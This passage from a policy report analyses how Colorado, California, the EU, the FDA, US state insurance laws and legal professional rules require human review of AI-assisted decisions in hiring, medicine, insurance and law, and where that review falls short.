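The Colorado General Assembly defined that review as one by a person with the authority to approve, change or override the decision and training to conduct the review. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. This definition is close to the one this report uses for human review, but adds training and access to information.

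The act requires an individual to conduct the review, and Staney reports that the November rules go further, saying AI "may not assist" the reviewer. An employer therefore can't answer a request for review by running the model five more times, and the reviewer can't ask a panel of models which parts of the file deserve attention.

The ban protects the reviewer's independence, but it also excludes warnings that could help the reviewer. In the trial with AI-trained physicians, warnings based on ratings from several models improved the physicians' reasoning when the advice contained planted errors. A Colorado employer can still use such warnings before it decides, but not in the review that an applicant requests.

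The timetable also limits what the review can achieve. The employer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. An applicant who receives the explanation on day 30 and asks for review immediately may wait until day 75 for an answer, by which time the finance director's post will often have gone to someone else.

Review on request also reaches only the people who ask for it. If 10% of wrongly rejected applicants requested a review and the reviewer caught 60% of the errors in those cases, the system would correct 6% of wrongful rejections. To learn about the other 94%, an employer has to audit some rejections that nobody disputed.

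### Reversibility and commercial reasonableness

The employer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define this phrase or mention whether a decision can be undone. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, however, the August draft of the rules presumed that an organisation must provide a review when it denies someone a basic need and the harm is severe and irreversible.

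That approach fits the cost formula, because a large and permanent loss justifies a more expensive check. But the department revised the draft in October and again before adopting the rules. An organisation should read the November text before relying on the presumption or assuming that a reversible decision needs no review.

A presumption limited to basic needs would be easier to apply to an eviction than to a rejected job application. Even where it applied, the review would come after the harm had begun. To prevent a wrongful refusal, a landlord would have to review the case before letting the home to someone else.

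### Who can enforce the Colorado act

Health care is on the act's list, but most clinical decisions are exempt. The act largely excludes health-care providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except when they make employment decisions. Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. A Colorado hospital that uses AI to screen job applicants must therefore comply, but the act's right to human review generally won't cover the hospital's use of AI to read scans.

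Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If he thinks an organisation can cure a violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An employer can correct a faulty review process in that time, but this may not help people who have already lost a job because of it.

Applicants cannot sue under the act, but they can sue under existing discrimination law, and an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software. In such cases, a court divides fault between the employer and the software's developer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The act also voids contract terms that shift either party's liability for discrimination to the other. Vendors therefore have a reason to care whether they can be liable for their customers' decisions, which is the question in *Mobley v. Workday*.

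Enforcement of Colorado's AI act is on hold for now. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes a federal court order of 27 April 2026 in the AI company xAI's case against the earlier Colorado law. The order also covers any replacement law, and it bars the state from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after final adoption of the rules to file that request. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the filing deadline is 17 December 2026.

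Under the order, the state can't later investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur before the pause ends, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The act still takes effect on 1 January, but an employer that ignores it that week may never face a state penalty for doing so.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

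Business groups objected to the rules before the attorney general adopted them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded to the October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, asking for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, a grace period, or staged deadlines. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but he pointed out that this promise does not bind it later and does not define those words. He also objected that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs.

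The complaint about time is strong because employers had 43 days between adoption and the start date, and many will need to change their software to record what recruiters see and do. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar concerns from technology, banking and other groups, which also feared conflicts with existing laws. The April court order eases the pressure but does not give employers a fixed date to plan for.

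The Chamber also wanted the presumption of material influence narrowed to match the statute. It can argue that the act requires an output to affect the outcome, and that seeing a score does not prove the score had an effect. But the legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point, and employers can rebut this one. The stronger objection is that an employer whose recruiters review carefully but keep no records may, in practice, be unable to prove that the review was careful.

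The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay instead urged the department to strengthen the rules. The act gives some grounds for their concern, since an employer can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable and applicants can't sue under the act over the refusal.

### California's narrower privacy rules

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions also start to apply to businesses on 1 January 2027, but fewer employers will have to change their practices than under Colorado's rules (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

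| | Colorado | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above one of three thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |
| Trigger | The output materially influences the decision | The output substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Before the decision | General notice that the organisation uses the software | Detailed notice, including how to opt out |
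| After an adverse decision | Human review on request, if commercially reasonable | Human appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out |

In California, software counts as replacing human decision-making only if the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions resemble those in the European guidelines, and additional AI outputs cannot meet them.

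California's rules would therefore probably not cover the manager who reads work samples, interviews the candidates and looks at their scores. In Colorado, the same manager's employer would start with a presumption against it. Both sets of rules would cover a recruiter who approves the software's list without analysing anything.

If the California rules apply, the business must either let people opt out and then decide their cases without the automated system, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Only opting out can prevent a wrong automated decision, but applicants have to do it before they know how the software would have treated them.

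Zweifel-Keegan notes that, under an exception for hiring, a business need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The exception therefore depends on the software's accuracy, which employers find hard to establish and five matching scores would not prove.

### Discipline and dismissal

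The EU's directive on platform work, which covers drivers, couriers and others who get their jobs through an app, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. A company therefore can't let software remove a driver and have a person review the case only if the driver complains. A dismissal can end a worker's income immediately, so a review weeks later may come too late. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

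California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, applies to discipline and dismissal and requires corroboration. That is a better safeguard than a signature alone because it directs attention to the evidence behind an accusation. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for long periods of inactivity, but her scanner had broken. Five runs on the same activity log would probably all flag her, and five different models might too. Their agreement would add no evidence about what she was doing, because they would all rely on the same log. Her supervisor or the repair record could supply that evidence if someone checks before the dismissal takes effect.

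## Medical and legal professional rules on using AI advice

Doctors and lawyers remain responsible for the advice they give, even if AI helped them prepare it. Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical advisory software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning.

### Software that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, explains the four conditions:

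- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, and software that advises patients directly fails the third.

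FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how the software performed in validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Telling a doctor that five runs agreed would not meet this condition, because it gives her no reasons she could examine.

The condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who could read a model's step-by-step reasoning still followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses. A product can therefore meet the condition and still leave many errors uncorrected.

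**Urgent decisions.** FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that time pressure increases automation bias. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance put this limit under the third condition, and the new version still does not define "time-critical". The examples partly clarify the term. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking and blood tests can avoid device regulation in practice, but software that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours cannot.

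Developers can sell software for urgent medical decisions, but they usually need FDA clearance or approval first. In effect, the FDA checks the product because doctors don't have time to check each recommendation.

A decision can be irreversible without being urgent. One product that the FDA does not intend to regulate estimates a patient's risk of dying after a lung transplant, to help plan the operation. The doctor has time to review the estimate, but nobody can undo the transplant. For decisions like this, the exemption relies on doctors' review without any measurement of how well they do it.

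The FDA still holds that software giving one specific answer fails the third condition, because it directs the clinician instead of supporting her. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

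A language model may itself determine whether only one option is appropriate. If it wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor sees a single answer when she needed a list. But lists aren't clearly safer. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single diagnosis.

### FDA's proposals for generative AI

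In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), and existing policy on decision support software is unchanged (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

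The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes rating a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposed tests, which include repeated runs and reworded questions. Systems that act on their own would also be tested on whether they stop for a human check before an irreversible action.

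Experts who grade the test results would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. FDA adds that this would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". It also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a product goes on sale. Innolitics, a consultancy that has urged FDA since 2024 to accept AI graders, welcomes both ideas.

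An AI grader of this kind would help assess a product, but it would not approve treatment for a particular patient. A grader that is independent of the developer can also still make errors that correlate with the product's, as Kohli's comparison of models from different developers showed.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could work well for advice that a doctor can later correct, but if the harm is permanent, monitoring protects only later patients.

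### Who may refuse to pay for care

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before giving a treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from the agency that runs Medicare, lets these plans use algorithms. But when a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

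The memo gives the example of care after a hospital stay. Software may predict how long a patient will need this care, but the insurer cannot stop paying merely because the predicted date has arrived. It must first have someone reassess the patient's condition, and running the prediction five times would not count as a reassessment.

A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity, as Whiteford's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* explains. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, similarly requires a physician or other qualified provider to review any denial, delay or modification of care, according to Becker's *States consider crackdowns on AI in prior authorization* (2025).

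RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on the subject in 2026. Five of them require a qualified person to take part in denials of care:

| State | Requirement for a denial | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A licensed physician or health professional makes the decision | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision | 1 July 2026 |
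| Colorado | A qualified professional reviews the denial before the insurer issues it | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider reviews and approves the denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | 1 January 2027 |

Alabama requires insurers to consider the patient's individual circumstances, and Illinois requires human review before an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed.

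These laws generally leave insurers free to approve care by software alone. Iowa allows AI to do the initial review, and Georgia lets it "participate in decision-making" (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Lawmakers were evidently more worried about insurers wrongly refusing care than about insurers paying for unnecessary care.

It is reasonable for these laws to prioritize denials. A wrongful denial can delay treatment until it no longer helps, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, so the insurer already has a reason to look for it. The patient's doctor has also requested the treatment, so these laws in effect escalate the cases in which the software's decision conflicts with a clinician's judgment.

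A rule that requires clinicians to review only denials misses the cases where the doctor and the insurer's software make the same error. Suppose the software would wrongly deny 100 requests and wrongly approve 300 for unnecessary treatment, some of it risky surgery. Clinicians who see only the denials can correct at most 100 of these 400 errors. The protection is even weaker if the doctor's request also came from AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians already use generative AI to prepare authorization requests and claims. An Indiana law partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider or billing professional to review AI-prepared claims before providers submit them.

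A required reviewer may also do little. After members of Congress pressed insurance executives about AI, Cigna's chief executive said it is "never used for a denial", KFF Health News reports. An insurer could truthfully say this even if its software picked out the requests to deny, as long as a doctor signed each denial. Utah's law requires more than a signature, because the reviewer's judgment must be separate from the AI's recommendation. But a reviewer who has seen a recommended denial may find it hard to judge the case independently.

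The state laws do not cover many patients. Most workers with job-based insurance are in plans that their employer funds itself, and according to KFF, federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Federal rules require a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government has not yet explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override many state AI laws, which could remove some of the state protections.

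### How much a lawyer must check

The American Bar Association writes model ethics rules that most states adapt for their own lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is not binding, but it offers lawyers guidance nationwide. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may violate the duty of competence. The appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

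In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. Under the opinion, less checking may also be enough for a tool designed for legal work, or for a limited task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with the tool.

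The contract example is sensible because the lawyer tests the summaries against the original documents. But the opinion does not specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate. If she checked 20 summaries and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. She might reasonably accept that risk for a first look at the contracts, but not if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

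Past experience with a tool is a weaker reason to check its output less. A commentary in the National Law Review calls the opinion inconsistent here, because it also describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target". The criticism is sound, since an update can suddenly change the errors a tool makes. A lawyer could repeat the sample test after each update, if the vendor tells her about it. Legal branding is also a weak reason to check less, since specialised legal products have hallucinated too.

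Some of a lawyer's duties apply no matter how good the AI tool is. Lawyers may not let AI advise clients or negotiate claims on its own. Before filing anything in court, they must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. They must also consult the client if an AI output, such as a prediction of how a lawsuit will end, will influence a significant decision in the case. The client could then ask for another lawyer's opinion before accepting a final settlement.

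### The signature on a court filing

In American federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written motion and similar filing. By presenting the document, the signer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", she believes its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Its factual claims must have supporting evidence or be likely to have it after further investigation.

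The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer bears this responsibility personally and cannot delegate it. She may use a junior colleague or a chatbot to prepare the brief, but having trusted either of them is no defence. Courts judge her inquiry by an objective standard, so good faith alone is not enough. But a lawyer who researched a point properly and lost has not broken the rule.

Rule 11 covers what lawyers file, which leaves out some of their most consequential decisions. If a lawyer trusts a model's assessment that a claim is hopeless and lets the deadline pass, Rule 11 does not apply because nothing was filed. The client must then rely on the lawyer's general duty of competence, and perhaps on a malpractice suit after losing the claim.

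Courts have disagreed about whether AI needs rules of its own:

- In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify that they would not use generative AI for their filings, or that a human being would check anything it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases.
- A local rule in the Eastern District of Texas, also from 2023, requires lawyers to review and verify computer-generated content.
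- The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule, then decided in 2024 not to adopt it.
- Under a policy in force since January 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it in their filings, but holds them responsible for the result.

Rule 11 already prohibits most of what these orders target, so a lawyer who ignores it may well ignore a certificate too. Disclosing AI use does not show that anyone checked the citations. Judge Starr's order was more useful than a bare disclosure rule because it specified what the lawyer had to check the text against.

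In July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts issued interim guidance for judges that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends that users independently verify AI output.

### Guidance in England and Wales

The judiciary of England and Wales first published guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must check any information from an AI tool before they rely on it. They may use AI for tasks such as summarising long texts. The guidance does not recommend it for legal research, because chatbots are a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently. Chatbots are more useful for reminding judges of material they would recognise as correct.

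This is a practical way to decide when to use a chatbot, because it depends on whether the reader could spot a mistake. But a judge may recognise a familiar legal test and still miss that a recent decision changed it.

The guidance generally does not require judges to disclose that they used AI to prepare a judgment. A party who loses a case may therefore never learn that a chatbot summarised the evidence, and so cannot ask whether the summary left something out.

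In June 2025, the High Court set out a stricter duty for lawyers in a judgment on two cases involving false citations. Anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports and the government's database of legislation, before relying on them in professional work. The court also called on managers of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply, since guidance alone had not been enough.

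### Whether a second AI output counts as verification

None of these rules treats agreement between AI outputs as a sufficient check on an individual decision. Judge Starr's order and the High Court's judgment rule this out most clearly, because they require comparing the output with the law itself. The insurance laws rule it out for denials by requiring a qualified person.

Opinion 512 is slightly less strict, since it does not define "independent verification". It would probably allow a lawyer to use a second model to look for gaps in a list of ideas. She still has to review the analysis and citations in a court filing herself, and in *Noland* checking with other chatbots was not an adequate substitute.

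These rules also don't set a minimum share of AI errors that the human reviewer must catch. Several set standards for the software instead. California requires insurers to assess their AI tools periodically and revise them for accuracy, Colorado's new insurance law requires accuracy audits, and Utah's prescribing pilots have targets for agreement with physicians. FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". That would measure the software against clinicians, but it would not show how many of the software's mistakes a clinician catches.

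A medical licence or a law degree shows general competence, but it doesn't show that someone can spot errors in a persuasive AI output. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan were fully qualified, but their diagnoses became much less accurate when they received faulty recommendations. Insurance regulators that already audit software could also ask insurers to test reviewers on old cases with known outcomes.

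### Why a named professional should answer for the decision

There is a case for making a named doctor responsible for a diagnosis even if a model is more accurate than doctors and a doctor's review makes its results slightly worse. A patient can ask the doctor for reasons, sue her or complain to a licensing board, which can stop her from practising. She also owes the patient duties of care and confidentiality that a software company may not owe. Without a responsible person, the hospital might blame the vendor, the vendor might blame the hospital's data, and the patient might get no answer from either.

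Someone who is responsible for a decision also has a reason to notice when a case is unlike those on which the model performed well. High average accuracy doesn't show that a model will work for a patient with a rare condition that the validation study left out. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how the FDA's "average clinician" standard would fit with legal accountability for harm. A device could meet that standard and still injure some patients, who would need to know whom to hold responsible.

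The objection is that the professional may be blamed for errors she could not have caught. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, a radiologist may be unable to see a cancer that the software also missed, and a doctor who has one minute to review each insurance denial cannot read the patient's history.

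A doctor may also face blame when she disagrees with the software. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality that a radiologist missed. A doctor who expects this may follow the AI to protect herself even when her own judgment is better, which would defeat the purpose of her review.

As written, the law is fairer than this objection suggests. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and malpractice liability generally depends on whether a doctor took reasonable care, so neither automatically punishes a mistake. It is also fair to blame a lawyer for an invented citation she could have looked up in a few minutes, but much less fair to blame a doctor for a subtle error in a risk score when she could not see the data behind it.

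Whoever sets the workload and buys the software should therefore share the responsibility. Rule 11 partly does this, since a court must normally hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. The state insurance laws place their duties mainly on the insurer, which decides how many denials each doctor reviews in an hour. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors would also help in individual disputes. If careful doctors with enough time miss a certain kind of error nine times out of ten, punishing the one who signed will not prevent the next error. The hospital or insurer would have to add a different check or stop using the software for that decision.
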